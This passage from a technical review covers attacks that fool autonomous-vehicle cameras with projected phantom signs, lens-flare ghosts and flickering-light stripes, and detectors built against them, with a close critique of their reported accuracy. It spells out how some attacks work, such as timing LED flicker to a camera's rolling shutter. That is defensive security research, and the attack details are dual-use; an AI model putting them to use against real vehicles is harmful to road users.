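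In the light expert's picture, the red ring merges with the white centre, and only the black digits stand out. If street lamps put about 13 lux on the wall and the projector adds 200, the digits have the same contrast as painted ones. The picture therefore gives little evidence of a projection, and the expert could easily classify the sign as real.

**Depth expert.** Between the two frames, the car moves 0.5 m closer. The sign shifts by 10 pixels, and so do the bricks at its edge. The motion changes smoothly across the crop, so the sign has no outline in the depth picture. A real sign on a post 15 m in front of the wall would shift by 10 pixels, while the wall next to it would shift by only 5. However, a real sign bolted to the wall would move like the phantom.

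The combiner has to decide from one high score, two uncertain ones and a wrong one. Dirt or shadow on a real sign could also look like the brick pattern, and a real sign bolted to a wall could also lack the outline, but a real sign would rarely have both. The combiner can learn that the two together are strong evidence of a phantom even though neither is conclusive alone, and it would probably flag the sign.

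The patent application shows four actual cases in which the experts disagreed and the combiner was right. In two, the light expert correctly classified a sign as real, while the context or surface expert did not. The other two were phantoms. The surface expert detected one that the light expert missed, and the context expert detected one that the surface expert missed.

### Reported accuracy and speed

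On the test images, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms with no false positives, and its AUC was above 0.99.

The group also trained a single network for comparison. Nassi and colleagues report a TPR of 0.976 for it, but the patent application gives 0.906, also at an FPR of zero. Neither source explains the difference. GhostBusters misses a quarter as many phantoms as the single network if the first figure is right, and about a sixteenth as many if the second is.

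It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using experts. GhostBusters had access to the surroundings, the previous frame and the additional 20,658 context images, whereas the single network, as the application describes it, worked from one crop of the sign. A fairer comparison would give a single network of similar size the same information.

The experts disagreed on 90% of the samples, which the group presents as a strength because it shows that they have different perspectives. It also shows that they are often wrong. There are only two possible answers, so at least one expert is wrong whenever they disagree, and the four error rates must add up to at least 90%, an average of at least 22.5% per expert. This applies to their plain verdicts, not to the zero-FPR threshold. The result evidently depends heavily on the combiner and on how well the patterns it has learned hold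 up elsewhere.

The group also added GhostBusters to seven road-sign detectors. Without it, between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms deceived these detectors. The 2023 article gives the success rate with GhostBusters as 0.01% in one place and as under 1% on average in another. The second figure is safer. A phantom succeeds only if the road-sign detector accepts it and GhostBusters misses it. GhostBusters misses 0.6% at an FPR of zero, and the most easily deceived detector rejects only 0.3% of phantoms by itself. If both figures refer to the same phantoms, between 0.3% and 0.6% must still succeed against that detector. A rate of 0.01% would also mean one success in 10,000 attempts, and a test set of 5,108 images is too small to measure that for one detector. The figure may be the fraction 0.01 mistakenly written as a percentage, or it may belong to the other threshold the group tested, the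 default score of 0.5.

GhostBusters has about one million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 138 million for VGG16, a well-known image-recognition network. On an NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card, it processed each sign in an average of 1.2 ms, or about 838 signs per second, and used about 35% of the card at that rate.

The group measured this speed on batches of 500 signs, but a car usually has only a few signs in view and cannot wait for more. The time for a single sign may differ, and it is unclear from the article whether the 1.2 ms includes the optical flow calculation. The depth expert also needs a second frame, which adds 33 ms at 30 frames per second. These issues probably don't rule out use in a car, but a manufacturer would have to repeat the measurement on the car's own processor, one sign at a time.

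### What each expert contributes

An ablation study removes parts of a system to measure how much each contributes. The patent application reports the TPR at an FPR of zero for every combination of experts. The table below arranges these results to show the effect of adding depth.

| Other experts in use | Without depth | With depth |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 15.0% |
| Context | 4.9% | 72.5% |
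| Surface | 79.6% | 99.0% |
| Light | Misprinted | 98.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Context and light | 22.1% | 98.7% |
| Surface and light | 0% | 99.3% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% | 99.4% |

Depth is weak alone but valuable in combination. Surface and depth together reach 99.0%, probably because, as in the brick-wall example, each rules out real signs that the other misclassifies. Removing depth from the full set lowers the TPR from 99.4% to 66.7%, while removing any other expert lowers it by less than one percentage point.

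Some of the other numbers are odd, because more information should not make a detector so much worse. The surface network alone detects 79.6% of phantoms, but the surface and light networks together detect none. Adding the light network to the context and surface networks reduces the TPR from 98.6% to 66.7%.

The likely cause is the zero-FPR threshold, which a single unusual real sign can raise. If one real sign gets the maximum score, no phantom can score higher, and the TPR is zero even if the detector ranks every other sign correctly. Each row's combiner is also trained separately, starting from random values, so another run might give that sign a lower score. The application reports no repeated runs.

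The small differences near the bottom of the table therefore mean little. Adding context to the other three experts raises the TPR from 99.3% to 99.4%, a difference of about five images even if every test image were a phantom. The results support using depth, but they cannot show that all four experts are necessary.

The ablation also includes the combination of experts used in an earlier version of the detector. In February 2020, ITS International's *'Phantom’ menace endangers AV passengers, says study* reported that the group was developing a model based on context, surface and reflected light, without depth. The Q&A on the project website of Nassi and colleagues still describes these three inputs and gives an AUC of 0.99. In the application's table, the same three experts have a TPR of 66.7%. The two figures may come from different recordings, but they are compatible, because a high AUC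 does not guarantee a high TPR at an FPR of zero.

### Leakage between training and test images

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training process, which makes the test too easy. Video makes this likely because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Real driving provides multiple views of a single sign, as Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) noted when they compared people and algorithms at recognising German road signs. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h records more than 100 frames of a sign as it approaches from 60 m away to 10 m.

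Suppose the software assigns each frame at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% have a near-copy in the training set, so a network can label them correctly by memorising the particular wall, lamp post or parked car.

The effect on the score can be large. Take an invented detector that recognises 99.5% of phantoms when it has trained on a neighbouring frame but only 60% of phantoms that are really new. Its measured TPR would be

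0.96 × 99.5% + 0.04 × 60% = 97.9%

On a new street, the same detector would miss four phantoms in ten.

The published descriptions of GhostBusters give an 80/20 split and do not mention keeping each drive, or all the frames of one sign, on the same side of it. The group appears to have split the data by image, since the training set of 20,432 images is exactly 80% of 25,540 and a split by whole drives would rarely come out so evenly. Until someone repeats the test with separate drives for training and testing, the TPR of 0.994 is best read as a result on recordings the detector had already seen in training.

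The test set described in the patent application also included phantoms on surfaces that were absent from the training set, which counts in the group's favour. However, the application gives neither the number of these phantoms nor a separate result for them. GhostBusters missed only 0.6% of all test phantoms, so if a fifth of them were on new surfaces, it missed at most 3% of those. If only one in a hundred was on a new surface, it could have missed more than half of those. The new surfaces may also have been in the same neighbourhood as the old ones and used with the same projector and camera.

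Two further forms of leakage are possible. The group set the threshold on the test images, so the FPR of zero reflects that choice and doesn't predict the rate on new signs, which matters a great deal in traffic. According to the application, the combiner was also trained on summary vectors "from the test data". This is probably loose wording, since the application elsewhere uses "test images" for the whole collection, but taken literally it would mean that the combiner was trained on the examples used to evaluate it.

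### Differences between the recordings

Separating the drives would not remove every problem, because the group filmed real signs and phantoms on different drives, the real signs all over the city and the phantoms in the area where it had set up the projections. The recordings could differ in street lighting, traffic, camera exposure or dirt on the windscreen, and a network can appear to detect phantoms by learning any of these differences. The mix of signs may differ too. If a certain speed limit appears often among the 40 projected types but rarely on the city's streets, a network can use the number on the sign to identify phantoms.

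A simple check is to cut patches of road or sky from both sets, well away from any sign, and train a small network to tell which set each patch came from. The network should do no better than chance on places it has not seen. If it does better, the recordings differ in ways unrelated to phantoms, and the detector may be using those differences.

The data also cover only a narrow part of the problem. All the phantoms were projected traffic signs, and the group filmed the real signs at night. The patent application also claims the method for pedestrians, vehicles, traffic lights and obstacles, but reports no tests on them. A context expert for pedestrians would need entirely new training, because people can appear almost anywhere. Night is the natural time for a projector attack, but a detector that runs all day would also have to accept real signs in sunshine, rain and low winter light. The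 training data contained no screens either, although the group's own attack on the moving Tesla used a television.

Nassi and colleagues advise developers not to treat a good test score as evidence of security, and to try a model on similar examples from outside the test set. They attacked GhostBusters with eight methods for deceiving neural networks, but those attacks did not test whether it works on another street with another projector.

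Someone who wants to rebuild GhostBusters can keep its inputs and networks and change the way the data are handled:

- Assign whole places and drives to training, validation or testing before extracting any frames. All the views of one sign or one wall then stay together.
- Film real signs and phantoms on the same drives, and film each wall with the projector off as well as on.
- Train the combiner on recordings that the experts have not used.
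- Set the threshold on the validation drives, then leave it unchanged for the test.
- Count signs passed as well as frames. A hundred frames of one phantom are closer to one test than to a hundred.
- Report phantoms on new surfaces separately, and repeat the training several times to see how much the TPR varies.

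## Training a detector to cover many projectors and screens

GhostBusters scored well on recordings from its own set-up, but an attacker can use a different projector. *MaboroshiOroshi* (Oyama, Iijima and Mori, 2023) reports that an earlier neural network for detecting phantoms in camera images was much less accurate on types of projector it had not been trained on. That description fits both GhostBusters and a previous detector by the same three researchers, so the finding may not apply to GhostBusters.

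The three researchers responded by changing the detector's input, using a Fourier transform to bring out brightness patterns. In 2024, they presented another detector, DeGhost. Developers can also change how a network merges its inputs, or train it to produce similar internal representations for phantoms from different devices.

### How a network learns the device

Cameras can pick up some of the differences in how projectors produce their pictures. Many single-chip projectors show red, green and blue one after another, too fast for people to notice. If such a projector cycles through the three colours 120 times a second, each colour lasts 2.8 ms. A camera with a 2 ms exposure then records the white parts of a phantom in only one or two of the colours, while a 33 ms exposure covers about four full cycles and records them as white. Projectors with three LCD panels show all the colours at once,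 so they never cause this tint. Laser projectors can add a grainy speckle.

Training can favour a trace left by one device over a trace that all phantoms share. Suppose all the training phantoms came from one single-chip projector, and a network could detect 100% of them by the projector's tint but only 80% by the texture of the wall. Training would then favour the tint. If an attacker used an LCD projector, which doesn't produce that tint, a network that relied on the tint would detect none of the phantoms, while one that relied on texture would still detect 80%.

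Adding the LCD projector to the training data is of limited help, because the network may still be able to rely on colour. If the LCD projector's white is slightly blue, the network can learn to detect "coloured tint or blue white" and reach 100% again without using texture. Each further device makes this list of cues longer, so the trace that all devices share becomes relatively easier to learn. But a network the size of GhostBusters, with about a million parameters, can learn a long list.

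The detector has to learn from several types of projector and screen and then work on types that were not in the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this task domain generalisation, and each type of device is a domain. An easier task, domain adaptation, allows the developer to collect unlabelled recordings from the new domain first. A car manufacturer can rarely do that, because the attacker chooses the projector.

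### Brightness patterns in DeGhost

The work behind DeGhost began with drones that follow a person. In *マガイノクラシファイア* (MagainoClassifier in English), Oyama, Iijima and Mori (2022) programmed a small drone, the Tello, to track people with the object detector YOLOv3. They measured how the brightness and size of a projected object affected the attack, then demonstrated the attack on the drone in field experiments.

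The phantom detector had an AUC of 0.996. At a threshold of 0.158, it missed 1.2% of the phantoms and flagged 2.6% of the real objects as phantoms. If a drone checked 30 frames a second and the errors were independent, it would flag a real person about once every 1.3 seconds. GhostBusters missed 0.6% of phantoms at a false positive rate of zero, but it was tested on road signs and in different recordings, so the figures do not show which detector is better.

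They varied the projector as well as the wall or screen in these tests. However, a high AUC over a mixture of devices is weak evidence about a new one. Take an invented detector whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for real objects and on 4 for phantoms from familiar projectors. At a threshold of 2:

| Phantoms | Average score | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
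| Familiar projectors | 4 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| New projector | 2.5 | 0.96 | 69.1% | 2.3% |

The AUC falls only slightly, but the detector misses 31% of the phantoms instead of 2%. The developer could lower the threshold if they had recordings from the new projector, but they don't have these before an attack.

*MaboroshiOroshi* changed the network's input. It uses a Fourier transform to bring out differences in how brightness changes in real and projected objects. For a picture of M × N pixels with brightness L(x, y), the transform is

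F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ L(x, y) × e^(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N))

The size of F(u, v) is the strength of a striped pattern with u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it. In the earlier example of a sign projected onto brick, eight rows of bricks would produce a peak at v = 8. The wall and its distance from the camera determine the position of this peak, so changing projectors doesn't move it.

The transform has other properties that could help with new devices. Using only brightness removes much of the colour difference between projectors. Doubling the brightness of the whole picture doubles every value of F without changing the pattern. Moving the object sideways within a plain crop doesn't change the sizes of F's values.

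A projector's pixels also form a regular pattern, so the network could still learn to recognize the projector from the transform. This should seldom matter at road distances. If a projector with 1,080 rows of pixels throws a picture 1.5 m high, each row covers 1.4 mm. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would have to be within 1.4 m of the picture to give each row its own sensor pixel. A drone is more likely to record the grid if it flies close to a picture from a coarse, pocket-sized projector.

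Oyama and colleagues found that a detector using the Fourier input was about as accurate as the existing method on familiar projectors and lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar types. This is the most direct evidence for changing the input, because it compares the methods specifically on unfamiliar projectors.

The DeGhost paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at the 2024 IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. According to a summary by Waseda University (2024), the researchers first measured how often phantom attacks succeeded from different distances and angles. They tested a DJI Mavic Air as a black box, without relying on access to its software, and a Tello running YOLOv3.

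They then tested DeGhost on several surfaces and with leading object detectors. It reached an AUC of 0.998, and a Fourier technique improved it further. The 0.998 is very close to MagainoClassifier's 0.996 and GhostBusters' score of above 0.99. All three scores leave little room for improvement on familiar data, so they are almost no help in predicting which design would work best with a new projector.

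### Fusion by attention

A detector can use processed versions of the camera picture, such as a Fourier transform, alongside the original. Processing can make a faint difference between phantoms and real objects easier for a network to learn, although it adds no information. GhostBusters uses an optical-flow picture in this way for motion. A network that takes several versions needs a way to merge them.

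One option is multi-head self-attention, a method in which the network calculates afresh for each image how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. In a simple version with three inputs, the original picture and two processed ones, a network first turns each input into a vector xᵢ. It then multiplies the vector by three learned matrices:

- The query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, describes the information that would be useful to input i.
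- The key, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, describes the information that input i offers.
- The value, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ, contains the information itself.

The match between a query and a key determines the weight:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, which would push nearly all the weight onto one input. The new vector zᵢ is a weighted average of the values.

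Suppose the scores for the original picture's query are 2 for the original, 0 for the first processed picture and 1 for the second. The formula turns these into weights of 67%, 9% and 24%. In another image, glare hides the texture in the original, and the scores change to 0, 0 and 2. The second processed picture then gets a weight of 79%. "Multi-head" means the network does this weighting several times in parallel with different matrices, then joins the results. One head might learn to compare textures and another brightness.

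The combiner in GhostBusters is also a neural network and can respond to combinations of evidence. Attention makes it easier to shift weight between inputs, which should help because each signature disappears under some conditions. But the network also learns its queries and keys from the training devices. If a new projector resembles one of them in one respect, attention may put most of the weight on an input that is useless for the new projector. This risk is a good reason to combine attention with training that discourages device-specific features.

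### Aligning features across domains

Before it classifies an object, a network turns the picture into a list of numbers, the features. An alignment loss adds a penalty to the training when features from different domains differ. With two such losses, training minimises

L = L_class + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L_class penalises wrong labels, L₁ and L₂ penalise differences between domains, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

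Two standard losses show how this works. Imagine a network with only two features:

| Objects | Feature 1: wall texture | Feature 2: colour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phantoms from projector A | 3 | 1 |
| Phantoms from projector B | 3 | 5 |
| Real signs | 0 | 3 |

The first loss compares the average features of the phantoms from the two projectors:

L₁ = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² = (3 − 3)² + (1 − 5)² = 16

The whole penalty comes from colour, so the network can remove the penalty by not using colour. Texture alone still separates phantoms from real signs. Setting every feature to zero would also remove the penalty, but then the network could not classify anything and L_class would be large.

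A second common loss, the triplet loss, compares three objects at a time. It requires a phantom to be closer to a phantom from another projector than to a real sign, by a margin of, for example, 1:

L₂ = max(0, d(phantom A, phantom B) − d(phantom A, real sign) + 1)

In the table, the two phantoms are 4 apart, but the phantom from projector A is only 3.6 from the real sign, so the loss is 4 − 3.6 + 1 = 1.4. If the network stops using colour, these distances become 0 and 3, and the loss falls to zero.

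The alignment has to compare phantoms with phantoms and real signs with real signs. Suppose a developer aligns all the objects together in two sets of recordings, one with 90% phantoms and the other with 10%. The texture feature averages 2.7 in the first set and 0.3 in the second. Making these averages equal would require weakening the texture feature, which the detector needs as evidence. This is another reason to film real signs in every recording session.

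Alignment can discard useful evidence even when the classes match. Moiré comes mainly from screens, while wall texture appears in projections, so a network trained to represent both kinds of phantom alike is less likely to keep either signature. It would still have the features that projections and screens share, such as flatness and an odd position, but these were among the weaker signatures when tested alone. A developer could instead train two detectors, one aligned only across projectors and the other only across screens, and flag an object if either detector does. This would preserve the evidence specific to each kind of phantom, but it could also increase false alarms. If each detector had an FPR of 0.2%, their combined FPR could be up to 0.4%.

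Alignment also does not guarantee that the detector will work on a device outside the training set. In the example, it removes colour because projectors A and B differ in colour. If both happen to have the same slight blur, the loss does not penalize the network for relying on blur, and a sharper projector C could still go undetected. The training devices therefore need to differ in as many ways as possible, and ten copies of the same projector would add little more than one.

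### Comparing results on familiar and unfamiliar devices

A detector's drop in performance on new devices is easy to misjudge if the results for familiar and new devices use different metrics. For example, a hypothetical detector might have an accuracy of 99% on familiar devices and a true positive rate (TPR) of 94% on new ones. Its error seems to rise sixfold, from 1% to 6%.

But accuracy reflects both missed phantoms and false alarms, while the TPR reflects only missed phantoms. In a test with 1,000 phantoms and 1,000 real objects, an accuracy of 99% means 20 errors. If all 20 were missed phantoms, the detector missed 2% of phantoms on familiar devices, and its miss rate on unfamiliar ones is three times as high. If all 20 were false alarms, it missed none on familiar devices, so the change can't be expressed as a multiple.

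Which devices are held out matters as much. For a detector trained only on projectors, a television is a much harder test than another projector with the same type of chip and lamp. The average detection rate can also hide poor performance on one device. If a detector catches 99% of the phantoms from each of four new devices and 74% from a fifth, its average is 94%, but an attacker who can try several devices would use the fifth.

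Missed phantoms can also be more dangerous when they come mostly from one projector than when they are scattered at random. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles' sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) classify an attack that succeeds in under 90% of frames as potentially inconsistent, but note that object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, can make an intermittent false object continuous. If a detector missed 6% of frames at random, a phantom would pass about once in 17 frames, and the software could require several passes before braking. But if the misses came mostly from one projector, that projector's phantoms could pass in frame after frame.

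### Comparison of the designs

*PhaDe* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presented a phantom detector for autonomous vehicles in the same year as DeGhost. No later detector of projected or displayed phantoms appears to have built on either. The closest later work is *AD2* (2026), which uses attention but targets different attacks. It looks for inconsistencies across space and time in images from several cameras. It was tested in the CARLA driving simulator against electromagnetic interference, blur caused by sound waves, and ghost objects added digitally to the images. These attacks cut the driving scores of two automated driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, by up to 99%.

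*AD2* detected the attacks better and with less computation than existing methods, but its approach may not work against projectors. A phantom projected on a wall is physically present in the scene, so every camera facing the wall records it in the same place. It also stays there from frame to frame, so it may look entirely consistent.

| Detector | Inputs | How it combines them | Test data | Evidence on new devices |
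|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | Context, surface, light and depth | Combiner trained on the experts' activations | Road signs projected at night | New surfaces included, but no separate result |
| MagainoClassifier | Camera image | One deep-learning model | Varied walls, screens and projectors | AUC of 0.996 over the varied conditions |
| *MaboroshiOroshi* | Brightness patterns from a Fourier transform | One deep-learning model | Real and projected objects | Much smaller loss on unknown projectors than the existing method |
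| DeGhost | Camera image; Fourier technique in the improved version | Deep-learning framework | Several surfaces | AUC of 0.998, not specific to new devices |
| *AD2* | Several cameras over time | Attention across space and time | CARLA simulator | No projectors or screens |

Some design choices have better evidence than others. For GhostBusters, the ablation in the patent application supports including depth, but it was run only on the group's own recordings. The comparison on unknown projectors supports using the Fourier input.

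A developer could measure what attention and alignment contribute by removing one at a time and testing each version on the same held-out devices. Results on devices used in training could be misleading, because a network without alignment can use traces specific to each device, so it may score higher on familiar projectors and lower on new ones.

### Building and testing a multi-device detector

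A developer can add variety without buying dozens of projectors. In the colour model from Gnanasambandam and colleagues, g = V × z + b, the developer can estimate V and b at every point on a surface from four photographs, taken with the projector off and then under full red, full green and full blue. The first photograph gives b, and subtracting it from each of the others gives the three columns of V. The developer can then use the model to calculate how any sign would look on that surface, varying the projector's brightness and colours at random.

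The photographs have to be raw and taken from the same position at the same exposure. The simulation leaves out speckle, colour cycling and screen flicker, so it can only supplement recordings of real devices.

For the test, the developer sets aside all recordings from one type of device and uses the rest to train the detector and set its threshold. The developer then measures the TPR on the excluded type and the FPR on real signs filmed in the same session, and repeats the procedure for each type. Excluding a type means excluding every unit that works the same way, so that a second copy of the same projector doesn't remain in the training data.

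The number of devices limits the conclusion far more than the number of images. Suppose a finished detector works on all n devices in a test, and the devices are a random sample of those an attacker might use. With 95% confidence, the share of devices on which it fails is then at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector works on every device in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all devices it fails on is 45% for a sample of five and 14% for 20. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 devices. The bound depends on the number of devices, not frames, so it is still 45% with a million frames from five projectors. Attackers also do not choose devices at random, so a test report should give the true positive rate for each device and highlight the lowest.

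## Detecting images and light patterns injected through the lens or sensor

Most of the signatures described so far come from the wall or screen that displays a phantom, but injection attacks need neither. False content can enter through reflections inside the lens, through the way the sensor records light, or through the connection between the camera and the driver-assistance software. In some of these attacks, a lamp illuminates a real sign, but people nearby see only a well-lit sign because the false pattern appears only in the camera's image.

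The traces depend largely on the camera's lens, row timing, colour filters and noise. This helps a car manufacturer, which cannot know which projector an attacker will use but can measure its own cameras in advance.

| Route into the image | Main effect | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Lens flare | Creates an object or alters a real one | Position fixed by a bright light and the image centre |
| Flickering light and a rolling shutter | Alters a real sign | Horizontal stripes tied to row timing |
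| Pulsed light and merged exposures | Alters the brightness of lit areas | Exposures that disagree |
| Near-infrared light | Alters a real sign | Shift towards red or magenta |
| Electromagnetic interference | Adds noise or lines over the scene | Noise that ignores the scene's geometry |
| Insertion into the data stream | Creates an object | Missing or mismatched sensor noise |

### Lens-flare ghosts

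When a strong light shines into a camera, a small part of it bounces between the lens elements before reaching the sensor and forms pale polygons, called ghosts, away from the light itself. An ordinary lamp produces ghosts of a single colour. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector instead, and its picture appeared inside a ghost. The object detector YOLOv3 found a stop sign there that was not in the scene. They could also change the classification of a real sign by laying a pattern over it.

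The bright beam also helps the attack by causing the camera's automatic exposure to darken the rest of the image, which makes the ghost stand out more.

Man and colleagues moved a flashlight around in front of a camera and found that each ghost keeps a fixed relation to the light:

G = O − (A − O)/r

G is the position of the ghost, A is the position of the light, O is the centre of the image, and r is a constant for that ghost. Suppose the centre is at (640, 360), the light is at (1040, 160), and r = 2. The ghost then appears at (440, 460), on the opposite side of the centre from the light and half as far from the centre. If the car turns slightly and the light moves 40 pixels to the right, the ghost moves 20 pixels to the left. A real sign would move to the right with the rest of the scene.

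A detector could reverse the formula that the attacker uses to aim the projector. The manufacturer would measure r for each ghost of its camera, and the software would check whether a detected object sits where a bright light should produce a ghost. At night, a match in a single frame is weak evidence. Ten street lamps with five ghosts each give 50 suspicious positions. If each covers 60 × 60 pixels and none overlap, they fill about a fifth of a 1,280 × 720 image, so many real signs would fall on one by chance. The opposite movement over several frames is much less likely to happen by chance. However, a light outside the picture can still cause a ghost, and the software then has no position A to put into the formula.

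Coarse detail is another clue. Only a small part of the projector's beam reaches the ghost, and the beam spreads with distance. With an $80 camera zoom lens on the projector, Man and colleagues could produce a ghost of 32 × 32 projector pixels from one metre away. By their formula, the same lens gives 8 × 8 at four metres and about 3 × 3 at ten. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of attempts at short distances, but the rate fell sharply further away. An attacker who knows the classifier can design low-resolution patterns that it misclassifies, so a successful ghost doesn't have to look like a sign.

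### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, so each row of the sensor starts its exposure slightly later than the row above. If a lamp changes colour faster than people can notice, different rows record different colours, and the image shows horizontal stripes.

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, an attack based on this effect. LEDs beside a real traffic sign illuminate it with a flickering pattern, while a roadside sensor tracks the approaching car so that the flicker can be timed to the sign's position in the image. The basic version makes the classifier misread the sign, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong label it outputs. A second version gives the attacker that choice, but someone must first clip a current sensor to the camera's power wire to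 detect when each frame begins.

*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an extended paper, gives average results from daytime drives past a stop sign at about 10 km/h. The basic version of the attack caused errors in 73% to 82% of frames, depending on how much the attacker knew about the classifier. The second version caused the classifier to output the attacker's chosen wrong sign in 82% to 83% of frames.

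**Stripe spacing.** If a lamp flickers f times a second and each row starts t_row seconds after the previous one, the stripes repeat every

1/(f × t_row) rows

The main camera in these tests, which is also in the reference design for Baidu's Apollo driving system, has a t_row of 30 µs. A lamp that flickers 500 times a second completes one cycle in 2 ms, so its stripes repeat every 67 rows. The second camera has a t_row of 27 µs, so stripes from the same lamp repeat every 74 rows. The spacing therefore has to be calculated separately for each camera.

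The exposure time limits which stripes are visible, because each row averages the light over its whole exposure, t_exp. If the brightness rises and falls smoothly, the share of the contrast that survives is

|sin(π × f × t_exp)|/(π × f × t_exp)

For the 30 µs camera with an exposure of 1 ms:

| Flickers per second | Spacing (rows) | Contrast that survives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 333 | 98% |
| 250 | 133 | 90% |
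| 500 | 67 | 64% |
| 800 | 42 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0% |

At 1,000 flickers a second, every row collects exactly one cycle, so all rows look the same. Faster flicker keeps at most 22% of its contrast. At this exposure, a detector should therefore focus on spacings of about 40 rows or more.

The upper limit depends on the size of the sign. With the 12 mm lens from the road tests, the focal length is about 4,000 pixels, so a 60 cm sign 20 m away covers 120 rows. That is enough to show nearly two cycles of the pattern from a light flickering 500 times a second. A street lamp that flickers 100 times a second needs 333 rows for a cycle, so it would shade the sign gradually instead of striping it. Guo and colleagues saw no stripes from road lights on traffic signs when they surveyed an urban area.

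If the light flickers at a steady rate, the stripes stay the same number of rows apart as the car approaches, whereas painted stripes would widen with the sign. GhostStripe removes this clue by stretching its light signal as the sign grows in the image, but it cannot remove the soft edges, because each change of colour spreads over t_exp/t_row rows. That is 33 rows at a 1 ms exposure and 133 rows at 4 ms. The whole sign covers fewer than 133 rows at 20 m, which explains why the targeted attack failed at every distance in laboratory tests with a 4 ms exposure. It worked consistently at exposures of 1/750 s or less.

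Stripes normally roll up or down from frame to frame, which changes the classifier's output. GhostStripe keeps them still by repeating its signal at the camera's frame rate. To test whether the remaining changes would reveal the attack, Guo and colleagues measured how much the classifier's output varied within windows of 45 frames. With a threshold that gave false alarms in less than 0.2% of undisturbed sequences, the targeted attack went undetected in 73.3% of cases. A threshold with 5.3% false alarms lowered this to about 30.3%. Checking the stability of the output therefore cannot replace examining the image.

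### The GhostBuster defence

The 2025 paper adds a defence called GhostBuster, which is unrelated to GhostBusters. It runs between the software that finds a sign and the network that classifies it. A perturbation detector first checks the cropped image of the sign for stripes. If it finds them, a second network, the sign restorer, tries to recreate the clean sign.

The perturbation detector uses no neural network. It works in five steps:

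1. It separates the crop's colour from its brightness, which gives two colour channels.
2. It compares each row with its neighbour, once from top to bottom and once from bottom to top, and marks every pixel where the colour value rises. This gives four black-and-white images.
3. It measures how consistently each row is marked. A soft stripe edge changes a whole row in the same direction, while lettering changes only parts of it.
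4. It discards the top and bottom 20% of the result, because the straight borders of some signs also look like stripes.
5. It flags the crop if the rows that score above 0.85 add up, over the four images, to more than 10% of the crop's height.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to make the same decision. Their synthetic data consisted of 400 clean signs and 400 with simulated stripes, for which they varied the exposure, sign size and number of stripes. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They also tested the network on a second set, taken from the real drives.

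| Method | Synthetic TPR | Synthetic FPR | Real TPR | Real FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Row pattern | 96.6% | 0% | 95.9% | 1.5% |
| Neural network | 100% | 0% | 73.8% | 0% |

The network was perfect on simulated stripes but missed more than a quarter of the real ones. The row pattern's true positive rate fell by less than one percentage point from simulated to real stripes. This is good evidence for building a detector around a known physical effect, particularly when real recordings of an attack are scarce. But the network was trained on only about 480 images, and more varied simulations might have helped it.

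The real test was also fairly close to the training data, because the group made the synthetic images from clean signs filmed on the same outdoor test site. The results therefore do not cover an unfamiliar camera or road. The false-positive rates are also imprecise. If about 80 of the synthetic test images were clean, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% at 95% confidence.

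The sign restorer is a CycleGAN, a type of network that learns to translate images between two styles without matched pairs. One half learns to turn striped signs into clean ones, and the other learns the reverse. Training penalises the network if an image changes after a round trip through both halves, which encourages it to keep the shape of the sign. The group trained it for 200 passes through the data. Only the half that removes stripes runs in the car.

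Restoration corrected 70.8% of the classifier's misreadings of real images attacked with GhostStripe. If the detector's misses are unrelated to the restorer's failures, the detector and restorer together should correct about 68% of these misreadings (95.9% × 70.8%). The restorer slightly changed the tint of real images without an attack, but the classifier still read every sign in them correctly.

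A false alarm does much less harm in GhostBuster than in a phantom detector. At 30 frames a second, an FPR of 1.5% means a false alarm about every two seconds while a sign is in view, assuming independent errors. A phantom detector with that error rate might make the car ignore a real sign, whereas GhostBuster passes on a slightly tinted image of the sign.

Results over whole drives were more modest. With GhostBuster running, the classifier classified every frame correctly in 5.8% of the attacked drives. It misclassified fewer than 10% of frames in 27.4% of drives, fewer than 20% in 52.9%, and at least 20% in the other 47.1%.

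On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots, the detector took 7.7 ms on average and the restorer 16.7 ms. The total of 24.4 ms fits within the 33 ms between frames. Guo and colleagues propose alerting the driver after a detection and using restored signs only until the driver takes over. They designed GhostBuster for coloured stripes and do not claim that it protects against other attacks.

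### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas by merging exposures of different lengths into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes attacking this merging with pulsed light.

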